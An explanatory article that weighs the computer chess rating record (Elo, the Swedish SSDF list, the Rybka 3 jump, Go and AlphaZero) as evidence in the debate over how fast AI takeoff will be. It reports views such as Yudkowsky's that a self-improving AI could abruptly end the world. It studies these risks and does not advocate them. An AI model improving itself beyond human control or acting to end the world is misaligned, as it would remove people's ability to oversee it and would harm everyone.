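# The computer chess record as evidence in the AI takeoff debate

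## What is being argued about, and how is chess strength measured?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study AI risk disagree about how long it will last and how smooth it will be. If takeoff is gradual, governments and developers can test weaker systems and prepare for stronger ones, but if it is sudden, they need to have safety methods ready beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, begins with a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, who expected change over decades, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected it to take between a few hours and a few years.

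Both sides of the takeoff debate argue from precedents, and computer chess is one of the best documented. Chess programs took roughly forty to fifty years to improve from the level of a human beginner to beyond that of the world champion, and some participants cite this as evidence for gradual progress. To judge that argument, readers need some idea of what the two sides predict about AI and what a chess rating measures.

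### Takeoff, continuity and speed

Writers use "slow" to mean quite different lengths of time. The research group AI Impacts quotes the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has since shifted. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, starts from the classic definition, the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and superintelligence, but finds both terms hard to pin down. She prefers to ask how fast physical technology will advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics, measured in years of progress at the old human pace per calendar year. On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI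 improves itself far past human level within months and then delivers centuries of technology in months or less. On the slow view, the same feedback loop has to wait for the automation of chip-making and the rest of the physical supply chain, so the change takes years, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

People often confuse whether progress is continuous with whether it is fast. Progress is continuous when ability follows its earlier trend, or a trend that bends smoothly. A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of ordinary progress it equals. If a measure that has been rising by 10 points a year suddenly gains 60, it has jumped by six years. Speed is only about how long progress takes. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is unbroken but very steep. Its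 example is a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That progress is continuous and very fast. Progress can also be discontinuous and slow, if a field jumps once and then improves little for decades.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, proposed the standard test of the gradual view. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any growing economy that doubled in a year would pass automatically. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years.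 Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%, so the test is whether the world will spend time in an intermediate stage. Christiano expects that it will, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, and an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third. The gradual view is also compatible with powerful AI arriving soon. In November 2026 Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that on the current trajectory there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

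Yudkowsky expects no such intermediate stage. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay and their subsequent conversation, he predicts that growth will stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ends the world. He accepts that a weaker system will come before the decisive one, but he doesn't think this helps, because a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He points out that the first nuclear pile to go critical in Chicago was slightly below critical an hour earlier, that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the Flyer, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have built no spacecraft. "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways," he writes. He adds that an AI able to improve its own design would be unlike anything in human experience, so trends produced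 by human researchers are a poor guide to it.

World output is an awkward measure for this dispute because its growth can accelerate suddenly even when AI progress does not. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short forum post, points out that AI may have no large effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of an economy of size 100 and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output over the next four years is 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year, with no four-year doubling before that, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though AI grew at the same rate throughout. AI could also advance rapidly without a jump in output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in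 the next 10 to 15 years. If they are right, neither of Christiano's doublings will occur in that time, however capable AI becomes.

Chess bears on the premise that a somewhat worse version of an ability reliably arrives some years before a better one, though it cannot settle the question about world output that rests on this premise. Whether the history of chess programs looks smooth also depends on the scale used to plot it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the underlying growth rate is the same.

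### The Elo scale

That scale is nearly always the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human tournament players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. For players A and B with ratings Ra and Rb, the score that A should average per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 2200 faces one rated 2000, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 76 points, for instance from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

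| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of the stronger player's expected points to the weaker player's, which is 10^(lead/400), so every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio by ten. A 200-point gain therefore multiplies a player's ratio against any fixed opponent by the same factor, whether the player is a novice or a grandmaster. If a player's rating rises in a straight line over time, that ratio grows by the same factor each year.

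After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the organisers choose. With K at 20, the favourite in the example above gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. A player whose rating is too low keeps scoring better than the formula predicts, so the rating rises until the predictions match the player's results.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore measures a player's strength only relative to a pool of opponents who have played one another, directly or through a chain of other players. Programs that play only other programs form a separate pool, and the level of their ratings is arbitrary until some of them play people with known ratings.

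The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated programs since 1984, has repeatedly shifted its whole list to bring it into line with human ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki records cuts of 17 to 22 points in 1986, about 70 in 1989, and 100 in 2000, the last because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans. A uniform shift does not change the gaps between programs, so it does not affect the measured rate of progress, but it does move the date at which the best program draws level with the best human. If programs are gaining 50 points a year, a correction of 100 points moves that date by two years.

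The rating gap between the best humans and the best programs is also hard to interpret, because they almost never play serious games against each other. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and programs now stand above 3500 on the Swedish list. That gap implies that Carlsen would score about 2% of the points against them. But this estimate relies on long chains of games between programs, and a difference in strength measured that way may not be the same size against people.

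### How a classical program chooses a move

Classical chess programs, the kind that dominated before programs learned by playing against themselves, combine search with an evaluation function. Search examines possible sequences of moves and replies. Its depth is measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. The evaluation function scores the positions at which the search stops. In its simplest form, it adds up the material on one side, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtracts the opponent's total. Practical versions add terms for factors such as king safety and pawn structure.

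The program assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for it. Suppose it has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has three replies to each. The search goes two plies deep, and the evaluation function gives these scores from the program's side:

| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | −2 | +4 | 0 |

After A, the opponent will choose the second reply, so A is worth +1. After B, the opponent will choose the first, so B is worth −2. The program plays A.

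The program can reach that decision with less work. After establishing that A guarantees +1, it examines B and finds that the first reply leads to −2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −2 and cannot be better than A. The program can skip the other two replies, because the opponent would avoid one that scored +9, and one that scored −5 would only make B worse. It therefore evaluates four positions instead of six. This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program is already guaranteed, here +1. Beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent, and it allows the same kind of cut at the program's own turns deeper in the tree. The pruned search always gives the position the same value as the full search.

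How much work the method saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have found only that it could get −2. Every reply to A scores better than that, so it would have had to evaluate all six positions. Programmers have therefore put a lot of effort into guessing the best move early.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a full search to six plies ends in 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only about 86,000 of them, and the same amount of computation reaches about twice the depth. Each extra ply still multiplies the work by about six, instead of 35, which is why the speed of the computer matters so much to a program of this type. A faster machine can look further ahead in the same three minutes.

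Searching deeper also makes up for crude evaluation. A function that only counts material does not detect that a queen is about to fall, but a search that runs one ply further includes the capture and counts the loss. The evaluation is still unreliable where the search stops. If the last ply is a queen taking a defended pawn, the program counts this as winning a pawn, because the search ends before the recapture. Most programs therefore continue past the nominal depth until no important captures remain.

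### The SSDF list

The longest continuous record of program strength comes from the Swedish association mentioned above, known by its Swedish initials, SSDF. According to the web page *SSDF* (2012), it grew out of a group of subscribers to the computer chess magazine *PLY* in 1979. It took its formal shape in 1984 and printed its first public rating list in the magazine the same year. Its members run the games at home on their own computers.

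The conditions resemble those of a serious human tournament. Each side has two hours for its first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, an average of three minutes a move. Each program uses its own opening book, a stored library of first moves. In matches between programs for personal computers, each program also runs on its own machine, so the two do not compete for processor time, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

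The machines are ordinary consumer hardware, which the association replaces as newer models come out. The newest test platform in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) was a desktop computer with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The list therefore leaves out the special-purpose machines that played the most famous matches against humans. Each rating applies to a program running on a particular computer, so a rise at the top of the list over a decade reflects both better programming and faster processors, and the rating alone does not separate them.

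Small rating gaps on the list mean little. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) shows a program called Rebel 16.2 entering in tenth place with a rating of 3544 after 209 games, five points behind Stockfish 12. The Elo formula gives a program with a five-point lead an expected score of 50.7%. If half of Rebel's games were draws and its opponents were about as strong as it was, 209 games would determine its rating only to within about 33 points either way. That is far too imprecise to rank neighbours on the list, but ample for tracking a rise of many hundreds of points over several decades.

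## How is the chess record used to argue for gradual AI progress?

The argument in its usual form comes from Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asks how long AI will take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein. A common answer is "hardly any time", because the two have nearly identical brains. Grace looks instead at tasks on which people have compared AI with humans for years, and starts with chess. Her reasoning runs as follows:

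1. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov.
2. Programs for Go, poker and backgammon improved in a similar way, and machine translation and automatic driving also seem to be moving gradually through the range of human skill.
3. AI for a single task therefore usually takes a long time to cross the human range.
4. A general AI combines many such skills, each crossing the range at a different time, so its overall performance probably won't rise much faster than theirs.
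5. General AI will therefore take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to at least that of an AI researcher.

Grace hedges this conclusion, noting that the games are similar enough as problems that they "could easily all be exceptions". Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in games, while general AI may advance through better algorithms or more training data. An AI that thinks the way people do might also gain far more from extra hardware than chess programs have.

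### How long did chess take?

Grace later gave a figure of about 49 years, rather than four decades, in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), of which she is the main author. It defines the human range as 800, a beginner's rating, to 2882, Carlsen's record. The crossing starts in 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein of IBM played at an estimated 800, and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list. The human record at the time was Kasparov's 2851.

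Stopping at Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov would give 40 years. AI Impacts chose the later date because winning one match does not establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Later results support this choice, since the next contests between world champions and computers were all drawn, including two that Kasparov played in 2003, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, a post on a programming blog. But another AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, treats the 1997 match as the point when chess AI became superhuman. Deep Blue also ran on special-purpose chips, while Rybka, the program behind the later date, ran on a home computer. The best machine of any kind probably overtook the best human between the two dates.

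The start date rests on much weaker evidence. The World Chess Federation adopted Elo ratings only around 1970, so any rating on its scale for a 1950s program would have to be a later estimate. AI Impacts took the figure of 800 from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find out where he got it. The year is also uncertain. Moravec (1998) gives 1956 for a machine rated 800, a level he labels "infant", in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, but in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he says that IBM had Bernstein's program in 1958 and that it "played atrociously".

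Grace's original essay reproduced a second chart, which L. Stephen Coles published in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* in 2002. It also cites no sources. It shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, some seven years before what AI Impacts believes was the first complete chess program. Coles apparently drew the chart before 1993, because the point marked "now" falls at about that year, so the part of the curve that passes Kasparov was a projection. The projection turned out roughly right, which is mild evidence that the trend was regular enough to extrapolate.

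| Start of the crossing | End in 1997 (Deep Blue) | End in 2006 (Rybka 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1950 (Coles's chart) | 47 years | 56 years |
| 1957 (AI Impacts) | 40 years | 49 years |

An error in the estimate of 800 matters mainly if the estimate is too high. If Bernstein's program really played at only 400, computers reached beginner level later. At 45 points a year, they would have needed about nine more years, which would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40. If the program really played at 1200, the crossing would still start in about 1957, because computers could not have entered the human range before they could play a full game.

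The 49-year total also fits the speed at which programs improved. The human range spans 2,082 points, and at 40 to 50 points a year programs would cover it in 42 to 52 years. This check is partly circular, because a rate calculated from ratings of 800 in 1957 and 2902 in 2006 already assumes the 49 years. A better check uses only the Swedish ratings. According to AI Impacts, the top program stood at 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020, a gain of 656 points in 14 years, or about 47 a year. At that pace, programs would cover the human range in 44 years. This calculation needs no ratings from the 1950s, but it assumes that early programs improved about as fast as recent ones.

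Four or five decades is a reasonable estimate for how long chess programs took to cross the whole human range, though the early part of the curve is guesswork. The estimate depends more on what counts as the human range than on any of these dates. AI Impacts cites 1500 as the rating of an average player and 2200 as professional level. At 40 to 50 points a year, a program would take 28 to 35 years to get from average to Carlsen's record, but only 14 to 17 years from professional level. It isn't obvious which of these stretches to compare with Grace's conclusion about general AI, because a chess beginner has only just learned the rules, while even a minimum-wage worker has had decades of practice at seeing, talking and handling objects. The chess record suggests that the step from a competent professional to the best human in the field would take about 15 years.

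### Do other tasks look similar?

Go programs also took decades to progress from beginner level to beating the best human players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that this took more than 30 years. Programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and in May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October, a newer version was winning 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the progression took at most 49 years. The early data are poor because Go programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace relies instead on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki.

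Go also shows that a crossing can last for decades and still contain a jump. In September 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the debate about takeoff speeds in an online chat, where Christiano calculated how far DeepMind's later program AlphaZero stood above the earlier trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in roughly five. Christiano thought extra hardware and inflated ratings explained some of the gap, but his best guess was still that AlphaZero had arrived about ten years ahead of the trend.

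Other tasks went faster. Backgammon programs took about two decades, and Grace acknowledges that AI needed only years for arithmetic, some narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games. She sets these aside as particularly easy or narrow, which is reasonable but leaves some room for choosing cases that fit. There may also be a selection effect. A reader commenting on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex post about Grace's findings, pointed out that people compare humans with computers only in fields where both can compete. When machines go from hopeless to unbeatable within a year or two, nobody has time to compile decades of ratings. The games therefore show that slow crossings of the human range are common, but are weaker evidence of how rare fast ones are.

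### From many skills to one general ability

Grace spends only two sentences on the inference from narrow AI to general AI, although the argument depends on it. The inference works well if general performance is an average of separate skills. Suppose a general AI needs ten skills, each of which takes 40 years to cross the human range, and each starts five years after the one before. The last skill starts in year 45, so the average takes 85 years to cross the range, rather than 40. Slate Star Codex considers a similar explanation for why machines spend so long at middling human levels, which is that they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Long after 1997, human players could still exploit kinds of position that chess computers handled badly.

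Many jobs do not work like an average, because a failure in one part spoils the whole. Take a job with 20 parts, all of which have to go right, and an AI that is equally reliable at each of them:

| Reliability on each part | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In this case, the separate skills improve gradually, and the AI goes from useless to fairly dependable during the last part of that improvement. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless".

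This weakens Grace's inference but doesn't reverse it. In the example, if each skill takes ten years to get from 80% to 99%, the whole job also takes ten years to get from 1% to 82%. Chess is a task of this kind, since a single blunder can lose a 40-move game, and programs still took decades to master it. Christiano argued that AI would improve continuously even on whole tasks, including making further AI progress without human help.

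A more serious difficulty is that a general AI may not be a collection of separate skills. The classical chess programs could only play chess, so a better search method didn't help with translation or driving. If a single system learns every task, one improvement in how it learns could raise all its skills together. Average progress would then no longer be slowed by skills improving at different times, and the speed of the crossing would depend on how quickly researchers improve the shared method. Grace answers that it "isn't clear" a more general method should progress faster than narrow AI, which is fair but isn't evidence that the general method will progress slowly.

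The chess record could be relevant to general AI even if general AI does not consist of narrow parts. This argument came up in a later session of the 2021 conversations, when several others joined Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked why the history of other technologies should matter. He said that whether some undiscovered algorithm can do human-level science without enormous computing power is just a fact about the physical world. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the history shows how useful ideas are distributed. In the technologies people have explored so far, including computer science, he said, progress has come from many contributions and seldom from one huge insight. He said a sudden leap to AGI with no weaker predecessors would be a "separate, additional miracle", on top of the acceleration he already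 expected from AI improving AI.

Shulman's use of chess is more modest than Grace's and easier to defend. His version treats chess as one observation among many about how often a single idea transforms a field, so the number of years progress took in chess does not have to apply to general AI.

### Who has used the record, and for what

Before Grace, Moravec was the main person to use the chess record, and he used it to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so its chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with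 an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he counted Deep Blue's near parity with Kasparov as support for his estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one tenth or one hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Moravec used his estimate and the trend in computer prices to predict that home computers would match the brain before 2030.

Moravec expected AI in general to progress much faster over the next fifty years than over the last fifty, even though chess programs had improved slowly. Most AI programs had been stuck on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computer companies lent chess programmers their best hardware for the publicity. He took chess as a sign of what the rest of AI would do once it had the computing power. He described computer performance as a flood that had covered arithmetic, had reached the foothills of chess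 and theorem proving, and would submerge the peaks, such as social interaction, within another half century. This resembles Grace's picture of many skills crossing the human range at different times.

In the Slate Star Codex post, the blogger Scott Alexander used Grace's data to argue against a view he had previously found convincing. Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI might cross it almost overnight. Alexander countered that AI took "fifty years or so" to cross the human range in chess. He then went further than Grace and suggested that AI making linear progress would also take a long time to cross the human range in common sense, scientific planning and political acumen. This argument avoids the problem of combining skills, but it assumes that progress in scientific planning will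 resemble progress in chess. Alexander himself raised the doubt that, if evolution produced human intelligence so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

In the 2021 conversations, Christiano used chess as evidence of smooth progress but made no claim about how long engines took to cross the human range. He asked Yudkowsky to predict the graph of chess engine quality over time. Yudkowsky guessed that it would jump a little for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. Christiano then pointed to the Swedish list.

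Shulman argues from both the smoothness of past progress and the time it took. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he says that software progress, as measured by Elo ratings in games among other things, has not been "drastically jumpy", by which he means ten years of gains arriving in one. He held this view before AI Impacts collected its data, and the data made him more confident. In the later session he added that AI had taken decades to cross the human range in many fields where people were working steadily, and called this "significant evidence" that AI would develop more smoothly than human intelligence and culture did. He also expects an intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AGI, and sees no conflict because a slow approach to human level does not rule out very fast progress afterwards.

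Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He compared Shulman and Christiano to observers at the dawn of the human species who try to judge whether an animal will ever leave the atmosphere by asking how high animals have flown so far. He also mentioned a contrary trend, that AI had been taking less and less time to get from par-human to superhuman performance. Alexander's later summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, lists chess engines among Christiano's favourite comparisons and AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's.

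By 2025 the argument about how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability had largely moved on to language models. Yudkowsky conceded that year that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. Some of his defenders replied that a crossing of a few years would still be very fast. They noted that the best models could barely reason until late 2024, and that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. Some people also compare today's AI with chess programs, which gained roughly 400 Elo points a decade, and think it is gaining on humans faster than they did.

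## Did computer chess ever jump ahead of its trend?

AI Impacts checked the ratings of the best chess program on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump that was ten or more years ahead of the trend. The largest, in 2008, was about four years ahead. The check was needed because programs could have taken four or five decades to cross the human range and still have covered most of the distance in a few jumps.

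### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rule behind these figures. For each new record,

size of jump = (new record − previous record) / past yearly rate − years since the previous record

The past yearly rate is the average gain per year between the first and last points of the trend so far. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The rule subtracts the time that has passed, so a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once does not count as having jumped.

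When the trend rises 50 points a year, a program 200 points above it is four years ahead. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the trend's rate, which in chess means 500 points. A program that far ahead would score about 95% against one on the trend line.

Applying the rule to the year-end leaders of the Swedish list gives the following results for some of the years with the largest gains:

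| Year | Gain in top rating | Average yearly gain until then | Size of jump | Leader on a faster machine than the year before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 111 | 79 | 0.4 years | Yes |
| 1999 | 134 | 59 | 1.3 years | Yes |
| 2001 | 102 | 61 | 0.7 years | Yes |
| 2006 | 94 | 56 | 0.7 years | No |
| 2008 | 303 | 57 | 4.3 years | Yes |
| 2018 | 96 | 54 | 0.8 years | No |

The top rating also rose by 196 points in 1985, but the list was only a year old, so there was no trend to compare this with. Apart from 2008, the top rating was never more than about 16 months ahead of the trend.

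Ten years is a demanding threshold for chess, since it is about a fifth of the time computers took to cross the range of human skill. But other technologies have far exceeded it. The wider project covered 37 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its past progress.

These results all depend on one set of ratings. AI Impacts copied its figures from a published table of year-end leaders and did not verify them. *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (Our World in Data, 2024) plots a similar series, but it isn't an independent check. Our World in Data read the values up to 2019 off a Chess.com video, which had taken them from the Swedish list.

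### The 2008 jump

At the end of 2007 the leading program was Rybka 2.3.1, rated 2935. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3, rated 3238. In between, the Swedish association had also started using new computers, with processors that ran twice as fast and had four times as many cores. The new program and the new machines appeared on the list together, so it's impossible to tell from the list alone which caused the jump.

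Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, separated the effect of the new machines from that of Rybka 3 by using two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, which did not change their hardware at the time. Both jumped when Rybka 3 came out. Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, announced that August that it had gone straight to the top of the CEGT list, with a rating of 3175 after its first 100 games. The change of machines gave the average program on the Swedish list 120 points, which is roughly how much the Swedish jump exceeded the other two. Subtracting those points leaves about 180 for Rybka itself. By the same rule, that is a jump of a little over two years, and enough for Rybka 3 to score about 74% against the previous leader on equal hardware.

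The other lists have faults too. At the start of 2012 the top programs on CEGT all lost around 200 points at once. The programs of 2011 still existed, so CEGT must have changed how it calculated its ratings. Grace thinks the rise of 2008 was real, rather than an artefact that the later drop corrected, because three separately run lists show it at the same time.

After the jump, the top Swedish rating stood still for four years and ended 2012 at 3221. If the leaders had kept gaining 57 points a year from the end of 2007, they would have reached 3219 by then. Rybka 3 had brought several years of progress forward, but by the end of 2012 the top rating was back on its old trend. The association used the same type of machine throughout those four years, which may partly explain the standstill.

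### What the Swedish list leaves out

Christiano produced the list to settle an argument in the 2021 chat between him, Cotra and Yudkowsky, but it did not settle it. He had asked about the chess curve because he suspected that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve rose for Deep Blue and for DeepMind's programs. He added that DeepMind had been aiming for a simpler and more general program rather than the strongest possible chess, and that he couldn't remember anyone saying the chess trend was breaking upwards. The Swedish ratings show neither rise, and his guess did not include the one real jump they show, in 2008.

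But the list could not have shown a jump due to Deep Blue, because it covers only programs on consumer machines. At the end of 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the top program on the list was rated more than 400 points below him. AlphaZero is missing too, because DeepMind never released it. So the best chess played by any machine could have jumped even though the curve for home computers was smooth.

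The list does include later programs that use neural networks to judge positions. Christiano thought the last rating he had was for an early version of this approach, and he wanted to see one more after programmers had refined it, which the list now provides. Stockfish 12 was the first such program to lead the list at the end of a year, in 2020, with a rating of 3573, up 44 points from the top rating a year earlier. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the association's final list, has Lc0 0.29.0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in first place with 3586. The top rating rose by only 13 points in the three years after 2020, about a quarter of what it used to gain in one year.

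Differences this small are hard to trust, because ratings drift after a program first appears. Stockfish 10 had 3529 points on the list that Sandin and Haworth published in December 2019, and 3502 by the end of 2023. Stockfish 11 fell by a similar amount from its July 2020 rating, which they also published. Lc0 0.29.0 became the first program above 3600 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, then lost 24 points as it played more games. Comparing programs within the final list avoids most of this problem. On that list, the leader of 2023 is 84 points above the leader of 2019, a gain of 21 points a year. That is faster than the rate calculated from the year-end figures, but still less than half the old rate.

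Part of the slowdown may come from the ratings rather than the programs. In the last list, Stockfish 16 tied its 40-game matches with both Lc0 and a version of Dragon, and the top ten programs were within 30 points of one another. Sandin called the top "extremely congested". When two programs hardly ever make a losing mistake, most of their games are draws, so a large improvement in play could produce only a small rise in rating. The list is therefore weaker evidence against a jump from neural networks than against one in the 1990s.

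The top rating rose by 1,955 points from 1984 to 2023, an average of 50 a year. It rose by 57 points a year up to the end of 2007 but by only 23 a year after the end of 2008. The jump rule doesn't count slowdowns, so the record can have no ten-year jumps and still not be a straight line.

The Swedish association stopped its list at the end of 2023. Other lists continue, including CCRL. Banks (2026) announced its latest update in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Figures from these other lists can't simply be added to the Swedish series, because each list sets its own zero point. Pohl (2026), who runs another list, fixes the program Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that realistic human ratings for such programs do not exist.

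### Gradual on which scale?

Where the Elo curve is a straight line, a program's odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. A gain of 50 points a year, for example, improves those odds by a third every year. The table below shows the same ratings on two other scales, with the 1984 leader and a player with Kasparov's record rating of 2851 as the fixed opponents.

| End of year | Top rating | Expected points for each point won by the 1984 leader | Expected score against a player rated 2851 |
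|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1990 | 2138 | 19 | 2% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 275 | 20% |
| 2007 | 2935 | 1,820 | 62% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 10,400 | 90% |
| 2023 | 3586 | 77,000 | 99% |

In the third column, almost all the progress comes at the end. In the fourth, almost all the change comes between 1990 and 2008.

The choice of scale can greatly change the size of a jump. The ratio in the third column rose by an average of 79 a year up to 2007, then by about 8,600 in 2008. If the earlier trend was linear, Rybka and the new machines were 108 years ahead of it, enough for AI Impacts to call the jump large. If it was exponential, the lead is again about four years. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases, and would presumably do so here, since the ratio had been curving upwards for two decades. But its researchers choose by judgement, without a formal test of which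 curve fits best.

Some jumps are large whichever curve is fitted to earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons were about 6,800 years ahead of the trend in explosive power if that progress was exponential, and 3.8 million years ahead if it was linear. The Swedish list shows no comparable jump in computer chess.

Elo is a reasonable scale for chess, though not the right one for every question. Players had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI takeoff, so nobody picked it to make the curve look smooth, and a given rating lead corresponds to the same expected score at every level. But Grace points out that progress which is slowing on one measure is always speeding up on another. For example, each doubling of a program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines but adds only a roughly constant amount to its rating. To judge whether self-improvement would accelerate, she suggests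 measuring the output of the process on the same scale as its input. Expected scores, which change much more abruptly than Elo ratings, are better for judging how much warning people will get before machines outplay them.

### Christiano's estimate for Go

Christiano faced the same question of scale when he tried to measure AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs. He first measured it in stones. A weaker Go player can place extra stones on the board before the game, and the number needed for an even contest shows how far apart the players are. Grace had found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though not evenly. In one contest against strong young players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another period it stayed the same for three years.

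Christiano estimated that the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, and that one of those stones came from more computing power. That improvement was almost exactly on trend. DeepMind's best later system gained about eight more stones. Christiano put the total at seven to ten stones above the trend, attributed about three of them to computing power, and concluded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend.

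Yudkowsky objected to measuring Go progress in stones and said Elo was the obvious choice. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. He also doubted that earlier Go programs had been as strong as their amateur grades implied, and if they were weaker, the jump would have been larger. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed gap in Elo, about 230 points by DeepMind's conversion, and that the Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted this.

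Christiano then redid the calculation directly in Elo and got a bigger jump, with AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate the rating gaps at the top. That gave seven to nine years, but his best guess after weighing everything was about ten, which he acknowledged was "just a lot bigger than 5".

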